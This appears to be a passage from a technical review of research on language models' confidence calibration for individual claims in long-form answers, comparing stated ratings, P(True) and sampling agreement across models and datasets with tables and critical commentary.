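| Llama-3-8B | Biographies | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.355 / 0.745 | 0.100 / 0.831 |
| | LongFact | 0.035 / 0.669 | 0.119 / 0.744 | 0.085 / 0.773 |
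| | WildHallucinations | 0.053 / 0.798 | 0.125 / 0.835 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | Biographies | 0.445 / 0.650 | 0.248 / 0.775 | 0.137 / 0.819 |
| | LongFact | 0.100 / 0.679 | 0.157 / 0.753 | 0.084 / 0.801 |
| | WildHallucinations | 0.197 / 0.681 | 0.206 / 0.798 | 0.127 / 0.813 |
| Qwen2-7B | Biographies | 0.415 / 0.642 | 0.265 / 0.755 | 0.109 / 0.838 |
| | LongFact | 0.035 / 0.626 | 0.139 / 0.779 | 0.063 / 0.819 |
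| | WildHallucinations | 0.082 / 0.704 | 0.172 / 0.812 | 0.095 / 0.825 |

Biographies were the hardest test. Only 40 to 50% of what these three models wrote about people was true, but their ratings were not correspondingly lower. Treated as probabilities, the ratings had Brier scores of 0.290 for Llama, 0.425 for Mistral and 0.397 for Qwen2, all worse than the 0.25 that a constant rating of 5 out of 10 would have scored. Sampling agreement did better, scoring between 0.167 and 0.190.

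The ratings carried some information about which claims were false, but less than the token probabilities from the same model's true-or-false judgements. P(True) with context had the higher AUROC in all nine rows. Part of the reason may be that a rating from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible values, so many claims tie, while a token probability can take almost any value. But P(True) was usually worse calibrated, with a higher ECE than the rating in seven of the nine rows.

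Sampling agreement ranked claims best in eight of the nine rows, and P(True) with context was slightly ahead in the other. But the stated rating had the best ECE in four rows, all on LongFact or WildHallucinations. Agreement still had the best Brier score in every row, though it tied with the stated rating for Llama on WildHallucinations.

Leaving out the answers that don't mention a claim made agreement much worse, with AUROC falling to between 0.585 and 0.656. Omission is useful evidence because when a model invents an award, its other biographies seldom deny the award but leave it out. If one of 20 fresh answers supports such a claim and the other 19 don't mention it, plain agreement is 1/20 = 0.05, while agreement without the omissions is 1/1 = 1.

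The paper also compares averaged claim ratings with a single rating of the whole answer. For Llama-3-8B's biographies, the single rating had a Spearman correlation of 0.405 with the share of true claims, compared with 0.738 for the average. The average also ranked answers better in seven of the other eight combinations of small model and dataset. But averaging did not always improve calibration. For Qwen2-7B's biographies, the answer-level ECE rose from 0.243 with the single rating to 0.407 with the average.

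### Why the ratings look calibrated on LongFact

Llama-3-8B's ratings have an ECE of 0.035 on LongFact, against 0.268 on biographies. This doesn't show that the model has a much better idea of what it knows about LongFact's topics, because the AUROC is only 0.669, which is lower than on biographies. Qwen2-7B has the same ECE with an AUROC of 0.626.

The likely explanation is that most LongFact claims are true. The Brier score of 0.120 allows a rough estimate of the share of true claims, $q$. For well-calibrated ratings, the Brier score is close to $q(1-q)$ minus the resolution, and an AUROC of 0.67 implies that the resolution is small. This gives a $q$ of around 85%.

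A made-up set of ratings shows how the two results fit together. Of 1,000 claims, 850 are true. The model rates 750 claims at 0.9, and 675 of these are true. It rates the other 250 at 0.7, and 175 of these are true. Both ratings match the facts exactly, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.12, the same as Llama's. About 79% of the true claims have the higher rating, but so do half of the false ones, so

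$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.794\times0.5+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.794\times0.5+0.206\times0.5)\approx0.65$$

An editor who checks the 250 lower-rated claims finds 75 errors, twice as many as she would expect to find by checking 250 claims at random. The ratings therefore have some use, but she misses another 75 errors, and the near-perfect calibration doesn't show that this half of the errors is among the claims rated 0.9.

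A model can get a low ECE on a dataset like this by habitually answering 8 or 9, but this fails when the questions get harder. About 48% of the claims in Llama-3-8B's biographies were true. If its ratings there were too high across the scale, as seems likely, an ECE of 0.268 means they averaged about 0.74. So the average rating fell by roughly 0.1 from LongFact to biographies, while the share of true claims fell by almost 0.4.

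### Larger models

The stated rating improved greatly with model size, but sampling agreement didn't. The table shows the ECE of the rating on biographies, then the AUROC of the rating and of agreement on each dataset.

| Model | Rating ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies (rating / agreement) | AUROC, LongFact | AUROC, WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 0.711 / 0.831 | 0.669 / 0.773 | 0.798 / 0.820 |
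| Llama-3-70B | 0.106 | 0.732 / 0.825 | 0.742 / 0.737 | 0.812 / 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.445 | 0.650 / 0.819 | 0.679 / 0.801 | 0.681 / 0.813 |
| Mistral-8x7B | 0.153 | 0.708 / 0.798 | 0.726 / 0.763 | 0.729 / 0.778 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.415 | 0.642 / 0.838 | 0.626 / 0.819 | 0.704 / 0.825 |
| Qwen2-57B | 0.232 | 0.693 / 0.823 | 0.713 / 0.783 | 0.772 / 0.817 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.114 | 0.716 / 0.834 | 0.771 / 0.766 | 0.792 / 0.777 |

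The drop in ECE is hard to interpret because each model rates its own answers. A larger model that writes more accurate biographies will look better calibrated even if its ratings stay just as high. This effect doesn't change AUROC, and the ratings' AUROC rose from the smallest to the largest model in every family on every dataset. On LongFact, ECE alone would not have shown this improvement in two of the three families. Between Qwen2 7B and 72B, for example, ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.061, while AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.771.

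The AUROC of agreement fell over the same range, again in every family and on every dataset. This may be because larger models repeat their mistakes more consistently. The drop could also come from the measurement, since *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* used Llama-3-8B to decide whether a fresh answer supports a claim, and a model that small may judge a larger model's text less accurately.

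The paper concludes that as models get larger, calibration stays stable for sampling and improves for self-assessment. The table supports a stronger conclusion, because on LongFact and WildHallucinations, a single stated rating per claim from Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B ranked claims slightly better than agreement across 20 fresh answers did. On biographies, agreement was still better by about 0.1. A general rule that sampling beats asking therefore depends heavily on results from small models and biographies.

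### Position in the answer

To see how confidence changes over an answer, the paper divides each answer's claims into five equal parts and averages the scores in each. The rating and both versions of P(True) fell steadily from beginning to end. Earlier work that measured confidence from the token probabilities of the text itself found that it rose. Here the model judged one claim at a time, so accumulated text can't explain the fall, but later claims may concern more obscure matters.

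Sampling agreement was lowest in the middle of a biography. The paper suggests that this is because answers open and close with general statements, such as that a person made a significant impact in their field, and fresh answers repeat these. The middle holds specific facts about careers and achievements, and each fresh biography includes different ones. Agreement therefore favors general claims, and a low score in the middle partly reflects how many other things the model could have mentioned.

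### Combining ratings with agreement

Combining two confidence scores can work better than using either alone when they make different mistakes. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that the self-assessed scores correlate with one another, as do the two agreement scores, but that correlations between the two groups are weaker. Combining a rating with P(True), which is also self-assessed, therefore helped little. Combining a rating with agreement helped on all three datasets for Llama-3-8B, the only model for which the paper reports this pairing.

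The simplest combination is a weighted average. If $A$ and $B$ are the two scores, then

$$C=\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B$$

where a separate labelled set determines the weight $\alpha$. The average has a blind spot: with equal weights, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.5, and so do scores of 0 and 1. The paper's remedy is to replace $\alpha$ with $\alpha+\gamma(B-A)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. Multiplied out, this becomes

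$$C'=C-\gamma(A-B)^2$$

so the method takes away a penalty that grows with the square of the disagreement. With $\gamma=0.1$, scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496, and scores of 0 and 1 give 0.4. A second variant multiplies $C$ by $1-k|A-B|$, which also lowers the score when the two sources disagree.

On biographies, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.831, the weighted average 0.844 and the version with the squared penalty 0.852. On WildHallucinations, the same three methods had AUROCs of 0.820, 0.870 and 0.883. Most of the gain in ranking therefore comes from combining the scores rather than from the penalty. Multiplying the scores, which needs no labelled data, gave 0.841 on biographies and 0.870 on WildHallucinations. The penalty mattered more for calibration, reducing the weighted average's ECE on biographies from 0.109 to 0.041.

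For Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the paper combined agreement with P(True) instead of the rating. AUROC on biographies rose by 0.031 and 0.008 with the squared penalty.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give an example of how self-assessment can add information to 20 fresh answers. They had Llama-3.3-70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of the five called him an Irish architect, so that claim had an agreement score of 0.6. In the biography they examined, the model went on to invent an architecture firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 claims were false. When they asked the model separately for Byrne's profession, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The fresh biographies had supported each other because they began with the same error, and asking about his profession without that beginning exposed the model's uncertainty.

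Fan and colleagues use such questions in place of stated ratings. They lower a claim's agreement score when the model's separate answers contradict that claim or earlier ones. Across six models, this raised the average AUROC from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on 50 LongFact prompts. The gain is modest, given that the extra questions increase token use by almost half over a sampling method that already checks every claim against every answer.

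A combination of confidence and agreement will probably need to be tuned for each model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, which covers two model families on short trivia questions and 100 biographical claims, found that a fixed average of the two measures did not work reliably across models.

### Rating during extraction or afterwards

In June 2024, Jiang and colleagues made the main comparison between ratings given during extraction and ratings given later, one claim at a time. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. For each of 100 people and 100 PopQA subjects, the model wrote five answers, one at temperature 0 (always choosing the most likely next word) and four with random sampling. They then split all five answers into claims and merged the duplicates.

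Each cell below shows AUROC, then AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve for false claims. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC about equal to the share of false claims. The agreement scores in this table use five answers.

| Method | Biographies: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | PopQA: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating during extraction | 0.537 / 0.437 | 0.540 / 0.394 | 0.536 / 0.486 | 0.508 / 0.449 | 0.499 / 0.325 | 0.568 / 0.473 |
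| Post-hoc rating | 0.748 / 0.641 | 0.701 / 0.531 | 0.675 / 0.593 | 0.623 / 0.533 | 0.640 / 0.415 | 0.663 / 0.556 |
| P(True), ten repeated questions | 0.609 / 0.521 | 0.756 / 0.633 | 0.580 / 0.500 | 0.614 / 0.656 | 0.642 / 0.585 | 0.572 / 0.583 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.835 / 0.726 | 0.812 / 0.651 | 0.801 / 0.712 | 0.758 / 0.676 | 0.744 / 0.516 | 0.735 / 0.616 |
| Agreement + post-hoc rating | 0.870 / 0.781 | 0.827 / 0.670 | 0.817 / 0.739 | 0.778 / 0.693 | 0.752 / 0.548 | 0.761 / 0.666 |

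Ratings given during extraction did little to separate true claims from false ones, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.568. Post-hoc ratings scored higher in all six columns, by 0.095 to 0.211. Jiang and colleagues conclude that asking a model to split an answer into claims and rate its confidence in them in one step harms the confidence estimates.

That may be right, but the experiment changed the meaning of the scale as well as the timing. A score of 0 means that a fact is obscure in the extraction prompt, but that it is false in the post-hoc prompt. Isolating the effect of timing would require using the same scale in both steps.

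The order also reversed on a third dataset, Natural Questions, a set of real search queries tested in the paper's appendix. Rating during extraction had an AUROC of 0.674 for GPT-4 and 0.539 for Llama-3-70B, while post-hoc ratings had 0.452 and 0.465, slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-3.5, the table gives identical values for the two methods on both measures, which looks like a copying error. Jiang and colleagues trust this dataset less because their checker more often marked true claims as false. However, random labelling errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. The post-hoc prompt may suit search queries badly because it introduces each claim as information about a person.

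P(True) was clearly better than the post-hoc rating for GPT-4 on biographies, but clearly worse for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. In the experiments on small open models, P(True) with context always ranked claims better than the rating, but those scores were token probabilities, whereas the scores here came from ten yes-or-no answers and could take only eleven values. On PopQA, P(True) had a higher AUPRC than the post-hoc rating for every model, even where its AUROC was lower. AUPRC depends heavily on the lowest-scored claims, so this suggests that when a model repeatedly answered "False", the claim was usually false.

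### Tied scores

Each claim in the pool came from at least one of the five answers, so in practice its agreement score can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Hundreds of claims can share one score, and agreement gives no basis for choosing which of them to check first. Jiang and colleagues add a post-hoc rating, so two claims that each appear in three answers get different scores if the model calls one "almost certain" and the other "fairly possible".

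With five answers, the addition improved both measures in all six columns. With ten answers, there were fewer ties to break, and the addition helped less. For GPT-4, it lowered the AUROC from 0.839 to 0.838 on biographies and from 0.771 to 0.762 on PopQA.

The sum can reorder claims that weren't tied, although the researchers describe it as a way to break ties. A claim that appears in four of the five answers and has a rating of 0.2 averages 0.5, so it ranks below a claim that appears in three answers and has a rating of 0.8, which averages 0.7. This does no harm while the ratings are informative. On Natural Questions, where they weren't, adding them lowered the AUROC of five-answer agreement from 0.731 to 0.596 for GPT-4 and from 0.737 to 0.634 for Llama-3-70B. Using the ratings only to break ties could not have lowered it so much. Giving the rating a very small weight, say a tenth, would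 keep it from overturning a difference in agreement.

Pooling the claims probably also makes agreement look better than it would on a single answer written at temperature 0. Four of the five answers were sampled randomly, which produces made-up claims that appear in only one answer. Agreement works best on these claims because no other answer repeats them, and a single temperature-0 answer would contain fewer of them.

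### Newer models

Bouchard and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models from 2024 and 2025, using 500 biographies and their 400 questions on science and geography. They took the claims from one answer per question and measured agreement with ten further answers. A small separate model estimated how strongly each further answer implied the claim, giving a probability instead of a yes or no, which makes ties rarer. The stated rating used nearly the same six phrases as the post-hoc prompt from 2024, and the model saw the original question along with the claim.

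In each cell, the stated rating comes before sampling agreement.

| Model | AUROC, biographies | ECE, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.21 / 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
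| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.06 / 0.17 |

Agreement between samples ranked claims better than asking the model did in all ten comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.17 on biographies and by 0.04 to 0.09 on the other questions, so asking was still not a substitute for sampling in these newer models. When asked to rate claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower AUROC than Flash on both datasets, and GPT-4o had a lower one than GPT-4o mini, so the benefit of size among the open models of 2024 doesn't extend to every pair of models.

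In some rows, the stated rating was again better calibrated, but this did not make it useful for finding errors. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE of 0.06 on science and geography is the best in the table, but its AUROC there is only 0.63. Its Brier score was 0.19, and because 73% of its claims were correct, stating 0.73 every time would have scored about the same. On biographies, a constant equal to each model's share of correct claims would have beaten the ratings of the other four models. Choosing that constant requires labels, but ratings that are supposed to reflect individual claims should still beat it.

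A few fresh answers are enough. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one to three raised the AUROC of agreement by 0.05 to 0.07, and that going beyond five added less than 0.01. They also tried turning each claim into a question and measuring how consistently the model answered it. By itself, this consistency measure did about as well as the stated rating on biographies and worse on the other dataset. A claim such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor" makes a poor question because she is also a comedian and a writer, so a model can give different correct answers about her profession.

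Confidence signals other than stated ratings can also rank single claims poorly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tests confidence signals on *SALT*, a benchmark whose labels don't depend on a language model's judgement. For many models, the signals have an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 on atomic units, and they do better on whole lines.

Bouchard and colleagues found that models were worse at rating whole sentences than single claims. On biographies, AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.67 for sentences, and ECE rose to between 0.28 and 0.48. The models seem to have made almost no allowance for the extra details in a sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims and 46% of the sentences passed the checker. If its ratings were too high throughout, the reported ECEs imply an average rating of about 0.93 for claims and 0.91 for sentences.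 If each of the roughly five claims in a sentence has a 0.93 probability of being correct, the probability that all five are correct is between 0.65 and 0.93, so an average of 0.91 makes sense only if the errors almost always occur together.

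## Experiments in which confidence is tagged sentence by sentence or as the answer is written

In the experiments described so far, models assessed the claims in a finished answer. A score written next to its sentence takes less computation and is easier to read, but few researchers have tested such scores without first training the model to give them. The largest set of results is in *LoVeC*, which Zhang and colleagues first released in 2025 and published in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, two small models from 2024.

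### Untrained models

The answers in this study cover 792 subjects from WildHallucinations, 183 people and the long-form version of PopQA. The "Vanilla" rows give the original models' results when they were simply prompted for tags. Other rows give results for two other methods. In one, the same models rate each sentence in a separate request that includes the whole paragraph. The other measures how well each sentence agrees with ten fresh answers.

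Each cell below gives ECE-M, then the Spearman correlation between score and factuality, both converted from percentages. ECE-M adapts ECE to sentences that can be partly true. Lower ECE-M is better.

| Model | Dataset | Direct tags | Separate ratings | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WildHallucinations | 0.060 / 0.091 | 0.221 / 0.134 | 0.243 / 0.478 |
| | Biographies | 0.241 / 0.012 | 0.253 / 0.108 | 0.265 / 0.588 |
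| | PopQA | 0.237 / 0.049 | 0.221 / 0.183 | 0.216 / 0.568 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildHallucinations | 0.263 / 0.289 | 0.192 / 0.351 | 0.177 / 0.432 |
| | Biographies | 0.288 / 0.355 | 0.190 / 0.395 | 0.170 / 0.530 |
| | PopQA | 0.277 / 0.237 | 0.200 / 0.362 | 0.165 / 0.485 |

Llama's direct tags were close to useless for finding errors. On the biographies, their correlation of 0.012 is indistinguishable from zero, because random tags would often give a correlation of 0.03 in either direction on roughly 1,100 sentences (about six per answer). On WildHallucinations, Llama's direct tags had the lowest ECE-M in the table, but their correlation was only 0.091, so the low calibration error didn't come from distinguishing wrong sentences from correct ones.

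Gemma's tags were much more informative than Llama's but worse calibrated. Two models of similar size and age can therefore differ more than two prompts do. On biographies, Gemma's direct tags had a correlation 0.34 higher than Llama's, while switching from direct tags to separate ratings raised the correlation by 0.10 for Llama and 0.04 for Gemma.

Separate ratings ranked sentences better than direct tags in all six rows. Both prompts use a scale from 0 to 10 with the same definitions for its ends, which avoids the problem in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where the meaning of a zero changed along with the timing. The amount of visible text still differs, since only a model giving a separate rating can read what comes after the sentence.

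Neither kind of rating was nearly as good at ranking as sampling agreement. The gap ranged from 0.08, for Gemma's separate ratings on WildHallucinations, to 0.58, for Llama's direct tags on biographies.

### What the direct tags measured

In these rows, the untrained Gemma and Llama models were probably scoring a fixed text one sentence at a time, rather than tagging sentences as they wrote them. Zhang and colleagues report Gemma's results in separate tables for iterative tagging, where the text is fixed, and "free-form tagging", where the model writes and tags together. The untrained rows appear only in the iterative tables. For Llama, a single table covers both settings and lists the untrained model in its own block, but the diagram of that model's calibration is for iterative tagging.

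The rows may be missing because both models often failed to produce the tag format from the instruction alone, and a sentence without a tag has no score to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Iterative tagging makes this failure less likely because the researcher can supply the opening tag. The paper's example inputs end with that tag, so the model only has to continue with a number.

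Giving the model examples of the format may help without any training. Liu and Wang showed untrained models handwritten demonstrations of their more complicated layout and drew five responses to each of 3,000 prompts. This yielded usable responses to 2,987 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,632 from Qwen3-4B. If format errors explain all the losses, Llama produced the layout correctly at least once for over 99% of the prompts and Qwen for 88%. That would be enough for collecting training data, but a product that needs five attempts per answer would lose most of the speed advantage of tags.

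Liu and colleagues also report scores for untrained models that stated their confidence as a decimal after each sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.60 and Qwen3-8B 0.54 across ten datasets, and training raised the averages to 0.84 and 0.83. The scale compares the stated confidence with the model's own consistency, not with the facts, so the scores can't show whether untrained models' tags separate true sentences from false ones.

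### Weak answers and weak sentences

The tags correlate better with factuality when they are averaged over a whole answer. For Llama's direct tags, the correlation rose from 0.091 for sentences to 0.300 for answers on WildHallucinations, and from 0.012 to 0.185 on biographies. For sentences, Gemma's direct tags had lower correlations than its separate ratings on all three datasets, but for whole answers they had slightly higher ones on all three. On biographies, for example, the correlation for answers was 0.431 with direct tags and 0.357 with separate ratings.

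A possible explanation is that direct tags mostly reflect the model's overall knowledge of the subject. For example, a model might give every sentence a 9 in an answer about a famous physicist and a 7 in an answer about an obscure one. These tags would rank the two answers correctly but wouldn't help find a wrong sentence in either. Separate ratings may vary more within an answer because the model rates each sentence without the earlier scores in its context.

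*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* distinguishes these two abilities by computing one AUROC from pairs of items drawn from all the answers and another from pairs within the same answer. The pooled figure can be high simply because correct items in easy answers outrank wrong items in hard ones. A person correcting a single answer needs the ranking within it, which Zhang and colleagues do not report in any of their tables. The same caution applies to any AUROC that pools claims about many subjects.

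### What training adds

After training, the same tag format gave useful confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on tagged answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the sentence's factuality. The correlation on WildHallucinations was between 0.57 and 0.63, depending on the algorithm and on whether the model wrote the text itself, compared with 0.091 for the untrained model and 0.568 for the main baseline, a sampling method called LUQ. It was 0.65 to 0.69 on biographies and about 0.63 on PopQA, although all the training questions came from WildHallucinations. Fine-tuning alone reached 0.51 to 0.59 on WildHallucinations but left the model overconfident. A low correlation from an untrained model therefore doesn't prove that a digit after each sentence is a bad format, but someone who can only write prompts can't expect the trained results.

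Even a trained model has to assign each tag before it writes the next sentence. The paper includes an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony. The third sentence states that the job of evaluating expert evidence passed from the jury to a panel of scientific advisors, and its tag is 8. The last sentence correctly describes the trial judge as the "gatekeeper" for such evidence, and its tag is 10. If the model had rated the sentences after finishing the answer, it could have lowered the third sentence's score because of the conflict with the last.

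This disadvantage doesn't show up in the overall figures. The trained versions of Llama ranked sentences slightly better when they wrote the text themselves than when they tagged a fixed answer. Correlations were higher by 0.02 to 0.08 on WildHallucinations and by 0.02 to 0.04 on biographies, but barely differed on PopQA. The sentences differed between the two settings, so the models may simply have written text that was easier to rate.

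### Earlier tags and later ones

To test whether a high first score raises later ones, Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores from the trained versions of Llama during iterative tagging on WildHallucinations. All three measures worsened for both models.

| Training method | Earlier scores | Brier score | ECE-M | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Visible | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 |
| GRPO | Hidden | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.430 |
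| DPO | Visible | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.604 |
| DPO | Hidden | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.523 |

GRPO trains the model by rewarding it for answers it generates, while DPO trains it to prefer one prepared answer to another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier scores act as a reference point, which lets the model concentrate on the current sentence instead of judging the whole text again. They conclude that seeing the scores does no harm and recommend leaving them in. They also state in the main text that earlier scores do not affect the model's confidence, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.14 in correlation.

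The experiment is weak evidence about bias. These models had learned to tag text that already contained scores, so removing the scores gave them an unfamiliar input, and almost any model might do worse on that. The description of the test also suggests that, from the third sentence on, the model saw only the current sentence and the one before it. If so, the test removed earlier text along with the scores, and either change could explain the drop.

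Replacing the earlier scores with wrong ones would be a better test. Changing the first tag from 9 to 3 would give direct evidence of anchoring if it lowered the tags on later sentences whose text hadn't changed. The test would be most useful for untrained models, which have never learned how to use earlier scores.

### Whether tagging changes the answer

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, asking for scores hardly made the model write less or limit itself to what it was sure of. On WildHallucinations, Llama's ordinary answers averaged 134 words and a factuality of 0.72. The three trained versions averaged between 131 and 134 words, with a factuality of 0.73 or 0.74. The researchers also read 100 answers from each model trained with reinforcement learning and found no repetition loops or fixed templates.

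These figures compare trained models with an untrained one, so they don't show how an instruction to add tags affects an untrained model. *DualStake* (2026) provides some evidence from an agent that searches for information before answering. The agent is asked for its confidence after each search, in addition to the usual request after the answer. Without extra training, it performed about as well with the additional requests as without them. The confidence scores apply to search steps and the final answer, though, so the finding may not carry over to a biography with a tag on every sentence.

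In Liu and Wang's system, the share of true claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies rose from 46% for the original model to 66% after the full training. But the researchers explicitly rewarded true claims in the last stage of training and used the ratings to filter out doubtful ones, so the improvement isn't a side effect of asking for confidence.

### Rating with the answer or afterwards

Meyer and colleagues tested two much newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, using only prompts. Their September 2026 study mostly concerns short answers. For each of 99 TriviaQA questions, the model gave an answer and a confidence in the same response. In a second request, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked it to state P(True) as a number. They also measured the answer's agreement with three fresh answers.

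| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Confidence with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| | Later P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Confidence with the answer | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| | Later P(True) | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |

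Neither time of asking was clearly better for ranking. Confidence given with the answer had a higher AUROC for DeepSeek, and P(True) had a higher AUROC for Sonnet. These differences, 0.036 and 0.022, are small given that DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. With so few errors, moving a single one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by more than 0.1.

The calibration gap for DeepSeek is harder to dismiss. Its P(True) averaged 0.776, although 91% of its answers were right. Rating every answer 0.91 would have given a Brier score of 0.083. The P(True) ratings, given later, scored worse than that, while the ratings given with the answer had half that error. Asking DeepSeek to check an answer may have lowered its confidence, but the wording of the request also matters, since rephrasing it moved the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

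Sampling agreement ranked answers worst for both models, the opposite of most results on long answers. All three new samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Three samples also allow only four possible scores, but that can't explain why some errors had unanimous support. Models tend not to repeat invented details when they write a long biography again, but they can give the same wrong answer every time to a short question about a common misconception.

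The high AUROCs do not extend to older models. On the same trivia dataset, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing, for untrained stated confidence with Llama-3-8B. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.594 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Newer models may be better at this, but Meyer and colleagues also corrected wrong labels by hand. A correct answer that a dataset marks as wrong looks like a confident error, so part of the gap may come from cleaner labels.

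### One hundred tagged claims

Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek Flash write five rated claims about each of 20 people. This is the most direct test here of an untrained model that rates facts as it writes them, although the output is a list, not prose. Sonnet 5 compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article without seeing the rating, and the researchers then checked by hand every claim Sonnet marked as contradicted. In the final labels, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12.

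The average confidence was 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, higher than that of any stated rating in the experiments on finished answers. But there were only five contradicted claims, so replacing one could change the AUROC by up to 0.2. One of the five had a confidence of at least 0.90, so a reader who checked only claims below 0.90 would have missed it.

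The results also depend on the 12 unsettled claims, which Meyer and colleagues leave out. The method of Min and colleagues would count them as not supported. Invented details are often unsettled, since encyclopedias rarely include information that would contradict an invented award, for example. Of the remaining claims, 94% are true and the average rating is 0.91, so DeepSeek looks slightly underconfident. If the 12 are false and their ratings were also around 0.9, only 83% of all the claims are true and DeepSeek is overconfident by about 0.08. Including the 12 could raise or lower the AUROC.

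The limit of five claims per person probably also helped, since it let the model leave out facts it was unsure of. The audit suggests that a recent model can give useful ratings as it writes. But the audit is too small to establish how useful they are, and the researchers didn't repeat it with Sonnet as the writer.

### Systems that reason or search before rating

Some systems from 2026 have the model do more work before it rates its claims. In Liu and Wang's system, the model reasons before it lists its claims, and in that reasoning it must explain in words how sure it is of each one and why, including the doubtful ones. One of their handwritten demonstrations is about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago. The claim that police killed exactly two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4 because sources disagree on the number, while the claim that they killed "several" gets 0.95. The final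 answer can then use the vaguer claim.

Liu and Wang do not report stated ratings from an untrained model, although one could be given this prompt. They take their "base" model's confidence from the probabilities of the words it wrote. The closest substitute for an untrained model is their model after the first stage of training, when it had learned the layout from examples with corrected ratings.

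| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, FactBench | AUROC, LongFact | AUROC, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, token probabilities | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Stated ratings after first fine-tuning | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Stated ratings after all training | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

Reasoning about each claim before rating it did not by itself produce good ratings. After the first fine-tuning, about half the claims in the biographies were true and the ECE was 0.361, which implies an average rating of about 0.88 if the ratings were too high throughout. Even after all the training, stated ratings ranked biographical claims no better than the original model's token probabilities had, though the two were measured on different text. The improvement was larger on FactBench, a set of questions chosen because they tend to cause errors. When Liu and Wang tried to train for true claims and good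 ratings with a single reward, about 95% of the ratings ended up above 0.9.

Abbasli and colleagues have models rate claims after the answer is written, without training them further. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, and models whose token probabilities are hidden rate each claim on a 14-step scale. The datasets contain short questions, so the results are weak evidence about long answers. With stated ratings alone, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.618 on TriviaQA, slightly above the 0.594 from rating the whole answer. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.370, so wrong claims tended to get higher ratings than right ones.

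They also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated ratings, which dilute the score for the final answer when the entire output is split up. For reasoning models, they recommend taking claims only from the final answer.

Goren and colleagues had better results on biographies with stated ratings from a model that had not been trained to give them. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to rate the claims in its finished answers, and compared these ratings with P(True) and with scores based on token probabilities. The stated ratings did best on the measures that matter most for the study's purpose of deciding which claims to make vaguer. This fits the trend among the open models of 2024, where larger models gave more informative ratings.

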